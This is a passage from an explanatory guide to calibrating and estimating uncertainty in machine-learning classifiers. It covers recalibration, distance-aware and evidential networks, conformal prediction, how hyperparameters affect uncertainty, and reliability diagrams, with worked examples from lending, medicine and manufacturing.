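Sinaga and Nair tested both methods on German Credit, a public dataset of 1,000 loan applicants labelled as good or bad risks. Each test covered only 200 to 250 applicants, but they repeated the tests on different splits of the data. The table gives the average ECE for five kinds of classifier. Random forests and XGBoost combine many decision trees, and a support vector machine is trained to separate the classes by the widest margin.

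| Classifier | Uncorrected | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.226 | 0.040 | 0.052 |
| XGBoost | 0.185 | 0.044 | 0.050 |
| Logistic regression | 0.062 | 0.045 | 0.052 |
| Random forest | 0.049 | 0.052 | 0.053 |
| Support vector machine | 0.046 | 0.046 | 0.056 |

Platt scaling cut the neural network's ECE by 82% and XGBoost's by 76%. The random forest and the support vector machine were already fairly well calibrated, and neither method improved them.

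The neural network was still a poor credit model after the correction. Its average squared error fell from 0.266 to 0.204, only slightly below the 0.21 that the base-rate model from the first section would get. That model gives every applicant a 30% risk, because 30% of the applicants in German Credit are bad risks. A bank that looked only at the 82% improvement could miss how poor the network still was.

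Isotonic regression did better than Platt scaling on artificial data, where a fixed rule determined every label. The true probabilities there are all 0 or 1, which suits isotonic regression because it fits a step function. On four real datasets, covering incomes, breast tumours, and radar and sonar signals, the uncorrected model did best in 36% of the combinations of classifier and dataset. Three of these datasets have fewer than 600 cases, so a correction fitted to a small sample may have added noise. A developer should compare the probabilities before and after correction on the test set.

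None of these corrections can detect an unfamiliar input, because they depend only on the scores. If a glossy casting and a matt one both get scores of 2, 1 and 0, they also get the same corrected probabilities. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) note in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* that a recalibrated classifier can still be confidently wrong when the data change.

The same limitation affects errors on familiar inputs. A correction that lowers 95% to 85% does so for both right and wrong answers. *Uncertainty-Aware Post-Hoc Calibration* (Gharoun, Khorshidi and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares each new case with calibration cases that have similar features. The method applies isotonic regression if the comparison suggests that the prediction is right, and lowers the confidence if it suggests a mistake. On two sets of small photographs, this left fewer confident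 errors than ordinary isotonic regression, with a competitive ECE.

### Measuring distance from the training data

A method has to use more than the final scores to detect the matt casting. Before its last layer, a network turns the image into a list of numbers called features. If a new part's features are far from those of all the training parts, the part is probably unlike anything in the training data. But if all the training parts were glossy, information about the coating doesn't help predict the labels, so the features may not include it. Distance-aware methods therefore change both how the network learns its features and how it uses them.

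*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) introduced one such method, the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP). Spectral normalization limits how much each layer can stretch the differences between inputs. In a residual network, where each layer adds a change to its input, this limit helps keep different inputs apart. SNGP also replaces the last layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each score a variance. According to the follow-up paper, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), this variance grows as a new input's features get farther from those of the training data.

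SNGP then lowers the confidence where the variance v is high, usually by dividing the scores:

zₖ / √(1 + λv),

where λ is a constant. This works like temperature scaling with a different temperature for each input. Suppose two castings have raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 for "sound", "scratched" and "cracked". If the divisor is 1.1 for a familiar glossy part and 4 for a matt one, the confidence is 64% for the glossy part and 42% for the matt one.

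The software can also draw random scores from the Gaussian process and average the resulting probabilities. *probly* (2026), which describes a software library for uncertainty estimation, uses 100 draws. Only the last layer has to be rerun, so this takes far less computation than 100 full passes.

Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ) gives each class a centre in the space of features. The score for class c is

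exp(−d² / 2ℓ²),

where d is the distance from the input's features to that centre, and ℓ is a length that the developer sets. With ℓ = 1, a part at distances of 1 and 3 from two centres gets scores of 0.61 and 0.01. A part at distances of 4 and 5 gets less than 0.001 for both. Because the scores don't have to add up to one, DUQ can reject every class, which softmax can't do. During training, a penalty keeps the features sensitive to changes in the input.

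Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) adds a second measurement to the softmax output. The developer trains the network with a limit similar to SNGP's, then fits a bell-shaped distribution to the features of each class. If a new part's features have a low density under these distributions, this indicates high model uncertainty. The entropy of the softmax probabilities measures data uncertainty. A blurred photograph of a glossy part should therefore have a high density and high entropy, while a sharp photograph of a matt part should have a low density whatever its entropy. The plant could use this difference as it would use an ensemble's mutual information.

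Gillis and Trappenberg write that SNGP matches a deep ensemble in calibration and in detecting unfamiliar inputs, with little more computation than one pass. But their summary table rates SNGP between medium and high on both, and the ensemble high. They also cite Postels and colleagues' warning that the results of such methods depend heavily on the network's design and training.

Fu and colleagues compared several of these methods on their heart, brain and liver scans, including deterministic uncertainty estimation (DUE), a relative of SNGP that also uses a Gaussian process. The networks classified every voxel, or small cube, of a scan. The table gives the chance that a wrongly classified voxel has a higher uncertainty than a correctly classified one.

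| Method | Heart | Brain | Liver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 0.971 | 0.985 | 0.986 |
| DDU | 0.972 | 0.981 | 0.986 |
| DUQ | 0.974 | 0.991 | 0.992 |
| DUE | 0.981 | 0.993 | 0.990 |
| Five-member ensemble | 0.981 | 0.992 | 0.992 |

DUE came close to the ensemble with a single pass, while DDU was no better overall than temperature scaling. DUQ found errors better than temperature scaling did, but its outlines overlapped the true ones by about 0.02 less on all three sets. The test scans did not come from separate hospitals or scanners, so the study did not measure how well the methods detect unfamiliar data, which is the main reason to use them.

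All these methods require the developer to train or retrain the network. A hospital that has already validated a network may prefer SegWithU, Fu and colleagues' own method, which leaves the network unchanged and trains a small add-on to predict where the network is wrong. In their tests, SegWithU ranked errors better than every other method on all three datasets.

### Networks that output evidence

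Evidential deep learning trains a network to report how much evidence it has for each class. If the evidence for class k is eₖ, which is zero or more, the network's outputs for K classes are

αₖ = eₖ + 1, S = α₁ + … + α_K, pₖ = αₖ / S, u = K / S.

Here pₖ is the probability of class k, and u is the model uncertainty. With two classes and no evidence, both probabilities are 0.5 and u is 1. With 49 units of evidence for each class, both probabilities are still 0.5, but u is 0.02. These two outputs correspond to the unknown coin and the fair coin in the first section. The α values define a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how plausible each possible set of class probabilities is.

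A training label shows which class was right, but not how much evidence the network should have. Suppose half of all castings with a certain mark are defective. If the network is certain that the defect probability is 50%, its average cross-entropy is 0.69. If it treats 20% and 80% as equally plausible, the average is 0.92, although the overall probability is still 50%. Training therefore pushes the network toward certainty about the probability, whether it has seen ten such castings or ten thousand. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) cites proofs that the loss functions of evidential learning are lowest when the distribution over class probabilities shrinks to a single point.

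Developers prevent this by adding a penalty on evidence, but the reported uncertainty then depends partly on the penalty's strength. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (Shen, Ryu and colleagues, 2024) finds that the model uncertainty remains even with infinite data, when it should vanish. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) concludes that the values are relative rather than absolute, so 0.4 may mean more doubt than 0.2, but neither number has a fixed meaning.

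*An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* accepts the proofs but treats evidential learning as a useful approximation, arguing that a suitable penalty and stopping training early can keep the distribution from collapsing. *Prior and Posterior Networks* (2021), a survey, distinguishes the uncertainty these networks report from ordinary model uncertainty, so a defender could argue that the critics are testing for the wrong quantity. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that evidential methods can work well in practice, but say they do so despite their poor uncertainty estimates. They suggest adding a measure of model uncertainty, which requires more computing.

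*On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) proposes that model uncertainty should fall with more data and rise with model size. It finds that deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout can also violate these principles, and offers a modified ensemble that satisfies them.

The criticism matters most if a plant uses the uncertainty to decide whether to collect more training data. If it only uses the uncertainty to rank parts for inspection, it can test the ranking on labelled parts and use the results to set the threshold. The test should include unfamiliar parts, because Gillis and Trappenberg report that basic evidential networks tend to be overconfident on inputs far from the training data. Prior networks address this by training on examples of unfamiliar inputs, which helps only if those examples resemble the inputs the network later receives. Posterior networks instead estimate how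 common an input's features were in the training data, much as DDU does.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives the user a set of possible classes, such as "harmless mole or another benign growth", and controls how often the set contains the true class. This is the second meaning of coverage, the share of sets that contain the true class. The method works with any classifier. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most common version, split conformal prediction:

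1. Choose a target coverage, such as 90%.
2. Run the finished classifier on n calibration cases that it did not see in training.
3. For each case, calculate a nonconformity score, which is 1 minus the probability the classifier gave to the true class.
4. Sort the scores and take the one in position (n + 1) × 0.9, rounded up, as the threshold.
5. For a new case, include every class for which 1 minus its probability is no higher than the threshold.

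With 500 calibration cases, 501 × 0.9 is 450.9, so the threshold is the 451st smallest score. If this score is 0.85, the set for a new case includes every class with a probability of at least 0.15. For a skin lesion with probabilities of 0.7 for a harmless mole, 0.2 for another benign growth and 0.1 for melanoma, the set contains the mole and the other benign growth.

The proof depends on exchangeability, which means that every order of the 501 cases (the 500 calibration cases and the new one) is equally likely. The new case's score is then equally likely to take any of the 501 positions when the scores are sorted. It is among the lowest 451 with a probability of 451/501, or 90.02%, and when it is, the set contains the true class. The proof doesn't depend on the classifier's quality, but a poor classifier gives the true class a low probability more often, which raises the threshold and makes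 the sets larger. If a hospital's sets usually contain every disease on the list, they are correct but don't help doctors narrow the diagnosis.

The 90% is also an average over all the calibration sets the hospital might have drawn. For any one set of 500, the coverage on future patients will be higher or lower. Angelopoulos and Bates explain that this coverage follows a Beta(451, 50) distribution, with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points. About 97% of calibration sets would give a coverage between 87% and 93%, but nearly half would give slightly less than 90%. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the standard guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution.

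A hospital that wants to be 95% confident of reaching 90% coverage can use a higher threshold. With 500 cases, the 462nd smallest score is high enough. Average coverage then rises to about 92%, and the sets become somewhat larger. The hospital could also collect more data. Angelopoulos and Bates consider 1,000 cases sufficient for most purposes, and coverage is then typically between 88% and 92%.

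The calibration cases must be new to the whole system. In the conference tutorial *Think Your Deep Learning Model Works?*, Vischia (2025) warns that the guarantee fails if calibration data leak into training or if the developer also uses them to choose the model. *Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records* (2026), a study of Parkinson's disease and similar conditions, therefore kept its conformal calibration records separate from those used for training, tuning and correcting the probabilities. Exchangeability also fails if the new cases differ from the calibration cases, for example when a factory changes its coating.

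### Why 90% coverage is not 90% for each person

Suppose a bank has 900 salaried and 100 self-employed applicants, and the prediction sets contain the true class for 93% of the salaried and 63% of the self-employed. Overall coverage is exactly 90%, so the guarantee holds, but a self-employed applicant has a 37% chance of getting a set that omits the true class. Angelopoulos and Bates note that no method can guarantee 90% coverage for every individual without further assumptions.

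In the first section, two of ten skin lesions with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 were melanomas. With the threshold of 0.85, none of the ten prediction sets includes melanoma, so both cancers are missed, even though coverage across all patients could still be 90%.

One remedy is to set a separate threshold for each group. The bank would calculate one from past salaried borrowers and another from past self-employed borrowers, which would guarantee an average coverage of 90% in each group. However, each group needs enough calibration data of its own. With only 50 self-employed borrowers, the coverage in that group could plausibly be anywhere from 81% to 97%. With eight or fewer, the method has to include every class to guarantee 90%. Even with plenty of data, the guarantee is an average within each group, so coverage could be much lower for self-employed people in one trade than for the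 rest.

Developers can also set a separate threshold for each true class. The Parkinson's study does this for its three diagnostic groups, and its method allows a different target for each. For skin lesions, a hospital could require that the sets include melanoma for 98% of patients who have it. It would need at least 49 melanomas in the calibration set, and preferably many more. If the threshold for melanoma were 0.95, the sets would include melanoma whenever its probability was at least 0.05, so all ten lesions would get a further check. The hospital would also refer more harmless moles.

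A different score can also help. In *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction*, Boman (2026) stresses that the size and usefulness of the sets depend heavily on the score. Angelopoulos and Bates explain that the simple score above gives the smallest sets on average, but tends to cover difficult groups too rarely and easy ones too often. Adaptive prediction sets instead include classes in order, most likely first, until their total probability reaches the threshold. If the threshold is 0.92, the mole (0.7) and the other benign growth (0.2) total only 0.9, so the set for the lesion also includes melanoma.

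### Sets with only two classes

Conformal prediction is less useful when there are only two classes, such as default or repayment, as in many finance and manufacturing decisions. A set that contains both classes always includes the correct one but doesn't identify it. Suppose a bank uses 90% coverage for 1,000 applicants and 600 of them get both classes. All 100 errors are then among the other 400, so 25% of the definite answers are wrong. Vischia goes further and says the method doesn't work for two classes.

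Conformal prediction can serve as a rule for referring patients. *Conformal Risk Prediction for Non-Alcoholic Fatty Liver Disease Using Gradient Boosting* (2026) applies it to a two-class diagnosis, where a prediction set may contain one class, both or neither. If the set is ambiguous, the method raises the patient's estimated risk as a precaution. An empty set can occur when the classifier is accurate and the threshold is therefore low. With a threshold of 0.3, a class needs a probability of at least 0.7 to be included, so a patient whose class probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4 gets an empty set. A hospital should refer patients with empty sets too. It should also measure the error rate among patients whose set contains a single class, because the coverage guarantee does not limit that rate.

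A developer can combine conformal methods with a score for unfamiliar inputs, such as the density from DDU. Angelopoulos and Bates show how to choose two thresholds together so that the system flags at most 5% of ordinary cases as unfamiliar and gives prediction sets with 90% coverage for the rest. A factory could send all flagged castings to an inspector. The procedure limits false alarms among ordinary glossy castings but does not guarantee that the system will flag unfamiliar matt ones.

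### Costs and guarantees compared

Every method in the table needs about one forward pass for each case. Recalibration and conformal prediction add so little computation that they would fit within the camera's time limit. A plant should time the other methods on its own processor.

| Method | Extra delay | Data needed | Retraining | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Negligible | A calibration set that includes some errors | No | Same chosen class; no guaranteed calibration |
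| Platt scaling | Negligible | A calibration set with both classes | No | None for calibration |
| Isotonic regression | Negligible | Preferably 500 or more calibration cases | No | Error bound that shrinks slowly with more data |
| SNGP | Small | Training data | Yes | None for a given error rate |
| DUQ | Small | Training data | Yes | None for a given error rate |
| DDU | Small | Training data, used again to fit the densities | Yes, unless training already limited the layers | None for a given error rate |
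| Evidential learning | Negligible | Training data; for prior networks, also unfamiliar examples | Yes | None; values are relative |
| Split conformal prediction | Negligible | About 500 to 1,000 calibration cases | No | Chosen coverage on average, if cases are exchangeable |
| Group-wise or class-wise conformal prediction | Negligible | About 500 to 1,000 cases for each group or class | No | Chosen coverage on average within each group or class, if its cases are exchangeable |

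## Settings that change the uncertainty estimate

Most of these methods have settings that developers usually choose to maximize accuracy. That can leave the uncertainty estimate badly wrong, because accuracy depends only on which class gets the highest probability. Doubling the scores in the smartwatch example raised the confidence from 67% to 87% without changing any decisions. Similarly, thirty dropout passes may put the probability of a casting defect between 0.18 and 0.22, or between 0.05 and 0.35. If the average is 0.20 in both cases, the decision is the same, even though the passes disagree far more in the second case.

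*Socrates Loss* (2026) reports that one setting in the training objective changed an image classifier's calibration but hardly affected its accuracy. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) reports the same pattern for a different setting, on two image datasets and two sets of science questions.

Label smoothing can have a large effect on the uncertainty estimate. It lowers the training label for the true class from 100% to, for example, 91%, and gives 1% to each of nine other classes. *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* compares Monte Carlo dropout with and without label smoothing, averaging the results over many network and training set sizes. The detection columns give the chance that a wrong or unfamiliar case has a higher model uncertainty than a correct or familiar one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

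| Training images | Accuracy | Detection of errors | Detection of unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 93.3% → 93.9% | 92.5% → 73.8% | 82.7% → 58.7% |
| House numbers | 68.1% → 68.6% | 80.1% → 64.2% | 78.6% → 85.1% |
| Small photographs | 60.7% → 60.6% | 73.5% → 58.1% | 68.8% → 63.2% |

Smoothing lowered error detection by 15 to 19 points but changed accuracy by less than one percentage point, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would probably have kept it. Smoothing pulls the output of every pass towards the same even distribution, so the passes disagree less.

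### Dropout rate

Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, worked out what dropout does in a very simple network, which predicts a number by adding up K weights. If p is the dropout rate and ȳ is the average value in the training data, the variance of the predictions across passes is

K p(1 − p) ȳ² / (K − Kp + p)².

With 500 weights and an average of 10, the variance is 0.050 at a dropout rate of 0.2 and 0.199 at a rate of 0.5. The formula doesn't include the number of training examples or the noise in them. When Verdoja and Kyrki trained such networks, increasing the noise tenfold raised the measured variance only from 0.058 to 0.076 at a rate of 0.2, and from 0.214 to 0.249 at a rate of 0.5.

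*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proves a related result for networks of any design, that duplicating the whole training set does not change the distribution of dropout predictions. New data are rarely exact copies, but a plant's repeated photographs of near-identical glossy parts come close.

In practice, dropout uncertainty often shrinks as the training set grows. *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* reports that when the training set was enlarged, this uncertainty fell 100% of the time for digits, 92% for house numbers and 77% for photographs. With deep ensembles, uncertainty fell only 42% of the time for photographs. *Concrete Dropout* (2017) offers a partial remedy for dropout by letting the network learn its dropout rate during training. On simple artificial data, the learned rate fell from about 0.5 with 10 examples to between 0.2 and 0.4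 with 10,000, and the model uncertainty fell too.

A more worrying problem for the matt casting is that dropout's uncertainty may not rise where there are no training data. In *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) trained networks to predict a number and left a gap in the training inputs. Two Bayesian reference methods became less certain inside the gap, but dropout gave about the same uncertainty everywhere. In a second test, with 10,000 training examples around an empty circle, the dropout network's predictions inside the circle were far off, but its uncertainty was no higher there.

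Two other studies suggest that the dropout rate matters less than this. Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, tried rates of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 on artificial two-class data. Higher rates made the smallest networks less accurate and worse calibrated, but had little effect on the larger ones. Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks*, trained ten networks at each of nine rates on three image datasets, and found that the rate had little effect within reasonable bounds.

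A setting can change the size of the uncertainty estimates without changing how cases rank, which helps reconcile the results. If a higher dropout rate doubles the spread for every casting, their ranking stays the same, so a threshold set on the new network's outputs works as well as before. But if the plant keeps the old threshold, it will refer far more castings.

A dropout rate that is too low makes the passes nearly identical, so the model uncertainty is close to zero even for cases the network gets wrong. A rate that is too high lowers accuracy and makes familiar cases look uncertain. The right rate depends on the network and the data. *Dropout Prediction Uncertainty Estimation Using Neuron Activation Strength* (2021) compares the uncertainty from pairs of separately trained networks and finds that the dropout rate that gave the closest agreement differed between datasets.

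Other training choices also change the uncertainty estimate. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) shows very different uncertainty maps for networks that differed in dropout rate, size or length of training. These differences could not be seen in the training curves, which showed convergence after about 500 rounds and no overfitting until 10,000. Ruijs and colleagues used 50 dropout passes on two networks that classify pictures of clothing. The ECE fell from 2.82% to 1.37% for the smaller network, but only from 5.66% to 5.61% for the larger one, which had overfitted its training data.

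### Number of passes and ensemble members

With too few passes, the same casting could go to an inspector on one run and to a customer on the next. A developer can check for this by running a few hundred cases twice and counting the decisions that change. Weiss and Tonella tried 2 to 100 dropout passes and 2 to 50 ensemble members, and found that about 20 were enough for most uncertainty measures, but not for the share of passes that disagree with the majority. With ten passes, this share changes in steps of 10%, so a plant may be unable to find a threshold that refers 8% of its parts.

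Grefsrud and colleagues found no significant difference between 50, 200 and 500 passes, or between 5 and 50 ensemble members. Extra passes only give a more precise measurement of the spread that the network and its dropout rate produce, so they can't correct a badly chosen rate.

Harris and colleagues advise trying several ensemble sizes, up to the largest feasible, and reporting the one with the most reliable uncertainty estimates. The developer should make this choice before opening the test data.

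### Prior strength

Bayesian methods start from a prior, an assumption about which values are plausible before any data arrive. Grefsrud and colleagues illustrate its effect with a simple estimate. If s of N cases belong to a class, the estimated probability of that class is

(s + α) / (N + 2α),

where α is the strength of a prior that favours 50%. The table applies the formula to castings, of which the plant ships those with a defect probability below 0.5%.

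| Prior strength α | 3 matt parts, none defective | 3,000 glossy parts, 9 defective |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.30% |
| 1 | 20% | 0.33% |
| 10 | 43% | 0.63% |

Without a prior, the plant would ship every matt part based on evidence from only three. With a prior strength of 10, it would send every glossy part to an inspector, although their true defect rate is probably low enough to ship them. A prior strength of 1 avoids both problems.

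In a neural network the prior usually applies to the parameters, so its effect is harder to see. Harris and colleagues describe a common version that adds the sum of the squared parameters, divided by 2η², to the training loss. A small η pulls the parameters towards zero, which tends to shrink the scores and lower confidence and, as η gets smaller still, accuracy too. When η is very large, the added term has almost no effect, so the network can become overconfident, as in ordinary training.

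### Evidence penalties and smoothness limits

An evidential network outputs high evidence even for its mistakes if its penalty on evidence is too weak, and low evidence for familiar parts if the penalty is too strong. Grefsrud and colleagues tried three weights for this penalty. The choice hardly mattered in their medium-sized network, but the accuracy of the small and large networks varied widely. The estimated uncertainty rose as the training set grew from 250 to 10,000 examples, when it should have fallen.

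*On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty*, which uses different data and a different measure of uncertainty, reports that uncertainty fell in 88% to 92% of steps. A developer can't assume either result, but can check which way the uncertainty moves by training once on half the data and once on all of it.

For the distance-aware methods SNGP and DDU, the developer has to choose how tightly to limit each layer. A layer of a residual network adds a change to its input. If the changes added to any two inputs differ by at most c times the distance between those inputs, where c is below 1, the layer multiplies that distance by a number between 1 − c and 1 + c.

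With the limit c set to 0.1 and ten layers, a glossy and a matt casting stay at least 35% as far apart as they began. But a sound casting and one with a hairline crack can end up at most 2.6 times as far apart as they began. If the crack changes only a few pixels, this may not be enough to separate them, and accuracy falls. With c = 0.5, the network can increase the distance between the sound and cracked castings up to 58-fold, but it can also shrink the distance between the glossy and matt ones to as little as 0.1% of its original size. Lower accuracy can therefore reveal a limit that is too tight, but the plant may not notice one that is too loose until it tests unfamiliar parts.

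### The calibration set

Recalibration and conformal prediction have few numerical settings, but the developer still has to choose the calibration set. A small set makes the correction noisy, and a large one leaves fewer examples for training. Ruijs and colleagues could easily spare 2,000 of their 70,000 images, but a hospital with 780 ultrasound images has far fewer to divide between training and calibration.

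The estimate also depends on the mix of cases in the calibration set. Suppose a plant calibrates on equal numbers of sound and defective castings, while only 2% of its production is defective. A part that then gets a 10% defect probability really has a probability of about 0.23%, so the plant would send it to an inspector when it should ship it. Underestimating the probability is more dangerous because defects will reach customers. This happens if the calibration set contains only parts that have already passed a first check, and the classifier is then used on unchecked parts.

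Both errors are easy to detect, because over a week of ordinary production the average predicted probability should be close to the share of parts that inspectors find defective in a random sample.

### Tuning on unfamiliar inputs

Choosing settings that best detect one set of unfamiliar inputs can make the classifier worse at detecting others. Label smoothing raised detection of small photographs from 79% to 85% for the network trained on house numbers, but the same setting lowered detection of house numbers from 69% to 63% for the network trained on photographs. A developer who had tested only the first pair would have adopted smoothing, and error detection would have become worse on both datasets.

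Such tuning can also select a bad classifier. Grefsrud and colleagues found that the settings that gave high uncertainty far from the training data mostly produced networks that had learned the ordinary cases poorly. Replacing the ReLU function with a smoother one sometimes raised the uncertainty there without reducing accuracy, but not consistently across their two datasets.

A plant that tunes its settings on matt parts should test them on a different kind of image, such as photographs taken through a dirty lens, because good results on matt parts would show only that the settings work for those parts.

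### Compression and lower precision

Developers often compress a trained network to run faster on a small processor, for example by storing numbers with 8 bits instead of 32. This leaves only 256 possible values. If the classifier's output spreads them evenly over probabilities from 0 to 1, they are about 0.0039 apart. A defect probability of 0.0055 is then rounded down to 0.0039. If that falls below the plant's threshold for inspection, the plant ships a part that it should have checked. An accuracy test would miss this error because rounding moves very few parts across the 50% line.

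Pruning, which removes parameters that contribute little, can change the spread between dropout passes. In Verdoja and Kyrki's formula, cutting the number of weights from 500 to 250 and retraining doubles the variance from 0.050 to 0.100. Software that prepares a network for a new processor may also remove dropout, since most networks don't use it after training. All 30 passes would then give the same output, so the model uncertainty would be zero for every part.

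### A tuning procedure

A developer can avoid most of these problems by working in a fixed order:

1. List the settings and the values to try, and set aside tuning data that are separate from the training, calibration and test sets.
2. Train every combination with at least five random seeds, the numbers that determine a network's starting parameters and the order of its examples.
3. Compare the combinations on a proper score, a measure that is best on average when the stated probabilities are the true ones. Cross-entropy is one.
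4. Report the average and the spread over the seeds, and treat small differences as ties.
5. Check that the chosen version also detects errors and unfamiliar inputs on the tuning data.
6. Fix the settings, the network and the thresholds, and only then open the test data.
7. Repeat the tests after any compression or change of precision or processor.

Harris and colleagues classify cross-entropy as a proper score and the ECE as improper. A developer who tuned on the ECE alone could end up with a classifier as useless as the base-rate loan model. But cross-entropy measured on ordinary cases doesn't show how a classifier handles unfamiliar ones, so the fifth step is necessary.

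The seeds matter because a single training run can score well by chance. Djupskås and colleagues trained the same network with 100 seeds, and its squared error averaged 0.384 with a standard deviation of 0.156. Suppose one setting has an average cross-entropy of 0.120 over five seeds and another has 0.115, each with a standard deviation of about 0.011. The standard error of the difference is 0.007, so the gain of 0.005 could easily be due to chance. A supplier who trains 20 networks and delivers the best should report all 20 results, because a hospital that later retrains the network once will probably get a worse result.

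Comparing repeated runs doesn't reveal a fault that they all share. In all four runs that Djupskås and colleagues compared, dropout failed to raise the uncertainty in the gap in the data. Combining networks trained from different seeds did raise it, but this amounts to training an ensemble.

### Tuning or a simpler method

Testing every combination of three dropout rates and three weight penalties, with five seeds each, requires training 45 networks. If each takes 2.6 hours to train, as the dropout network in the crash-simulation study did, the search takes about five days on one GPU, which is feasible for a small manufacturer. *Enhancing Monte Carlo Dropout Performance for Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) suggests using search algorithms to find the dropout rate, which may reduce the number of runs.

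Labelled cases are scarcer. If the hospital with 780 images sets aside a tenth for tuning, it has 78 images to compare nine combinations on. A network that is right 90% of the time misclassifies about eight of them, and the choice of combination would depend largely on those eight.

A single network with temperature scaling has one extra setting, which the software fits automatically. In Weiss and Tonella's tests on three image datasets, the plain confidence of a single network was about as good as Monte Carlo dropout for deciding which predictions to reject. Ensembles did best overall. A type of Bayesian network called Flipout did worst, and its training sometimes failed completely.

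A hospital or plant with little data should start with a single recalibrated network. If it has enough computing power to train several networks, an ensemble is a better next step than dropout, because its main extra setting is the number of members, and the exact number seems to matter little above five. Distance-aware and evidential methods are worth tuning only if unfamiliar inputs are a serious danger and the organization can test on several kinds of them.

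## Testing whether stated probabilities match outcomes

Whichever method and settings a developer chooses, someone has to compare the finished classifier's probabilities with actual outcomes, using cases that played no part in building it. A hospital, bank or factory can do this in the following order:

1. Write down the model version, the analysis and the pass mark before looking at any test results.
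2. Collect test cases as they arrive in ordinary use, and find out the true outcome of each.
3. Compare the average predicted probability with the overall frequency of the event.
4. Draw a reliability diagram with error bars.
5. Calculate a summary of the calibration error, and the value a perfectly calibrated model would get on the same test.
6. Calculate a proper score, and compare it with the score of a model that always predicts the overall frequency.
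7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 for each class and each important subgroup.
8. Test the error rate at the threshold where the organization will act.

For conformal prediction sets, the share of sets that contain the true class takes the place of steps 3 to 5.

The test should include cases that the software would reject. Suppose a skin app discards 50 of 1,000 photographs as too blurred and classifies 900 of the other 950 correctly, an accuracy of 94.7%. The FDA suggests also calculating the accuracy as if the app had got all 50 discarded cases wrong, which would lower it to 90%.

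### The reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots observed frequencies against stated probabilities. The points of a perfectly calibrated classifier lie on the diagonal, apart from chance variation. To draw the diagram, the tester sorts the cases into bins by confidence and calculates the average confidence and the accuracy in each bin. The table shows these values for an invented test of a retinal classifier on 1,000 scans.

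| Confidence | Scans | Average confidence | Accuracy | Expected range | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 100 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.45–0.65 | 0.01 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 100 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.56–0.74 | 0.05 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 150 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.68–0.82 | 0.05 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 250 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.82–0.90 | 0.06 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 400 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.94–0.98 | 0.04 |

If the stated confidence were right, the accuracy would fall within the expected range, called a consistency bar, about 95% of the time. In the top two bins it falls outside, so the classifier is overconfident there. The gap between confidence and accuracy is larger in the 0.7–0.8 bin than in the top bin, but it could be due to chance because the 0.7–0.8 bin has only 150 scans.

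The range applies to each bin separately, so a perfectly calibrated classifier has a 23% chance of falling outside at least one of the five ranges, but only about a 2% chance of falling outside two or more.

Confidence bars are instead centred on the observed accuracy and show which true accuracies are plausible. For the bin from 0.8 to 0.9, the bar runs from about 75% to 84%. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) uses consistency bars by default because they show whether chance alone could explain the difference from the diagonal. Confidence bars are more useful to a buyer who needs to know how large the error might be.

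The diagram can change noticeably when the tester moves the edges of the bins. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) therefore uses isotonic regression to choose the bins, so two testers with the same data get the same diagram. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) points to reliabilitydiag, a free R package that draws these diagrams with consistency bands.

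### Expected calibration error and its faults

The ECE condenses the table into one number by weighting each bin's gap by its share of the cases:

ECE = Σ (cases in bin / all cases) × |accuracy − average confidence|.

For the retinal classifier, this is 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.15 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.06 + 0.4 × 0.04, or about 0.045.

A perfectly calibrated model would not get an ECE of zero. The accuracy in each bin differs a little from the confidence by chance, and the ECE counts every difference as an error, whatever its direction. With n cases, M bins of equal size and an accuracy near p in every bin, a perfect model's ECE is about

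0.8 × √(p(1 − p) × M / n).

With 1,000 cases, 15 bins and 80% accuracy, a perfectly calibrated classifier would get an ECE of about 0.04, so a supplier who reports that figure may have a perfectly calibrated classifier. With 10,000 cases, the figure falls to about 0.012. On the 24 test images of the shaver study, a perfectly calibrated model with 80% accuracy would get an ECE of about 0.2 with ten bins, close to the study's 0.197 and 0.245.

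A tester can find the right comparison figure by simulation. The software replaces the real outcomes with random ones drawn according to the stated probabilities, recalculates the ECE, and repeats both steps a thousand times. For the retinal test, the simulated ECEs would average about 0.02, and about 95% of them would be below 0.03, so the measured ECE of 0.045 is good evidence of miscalibration.

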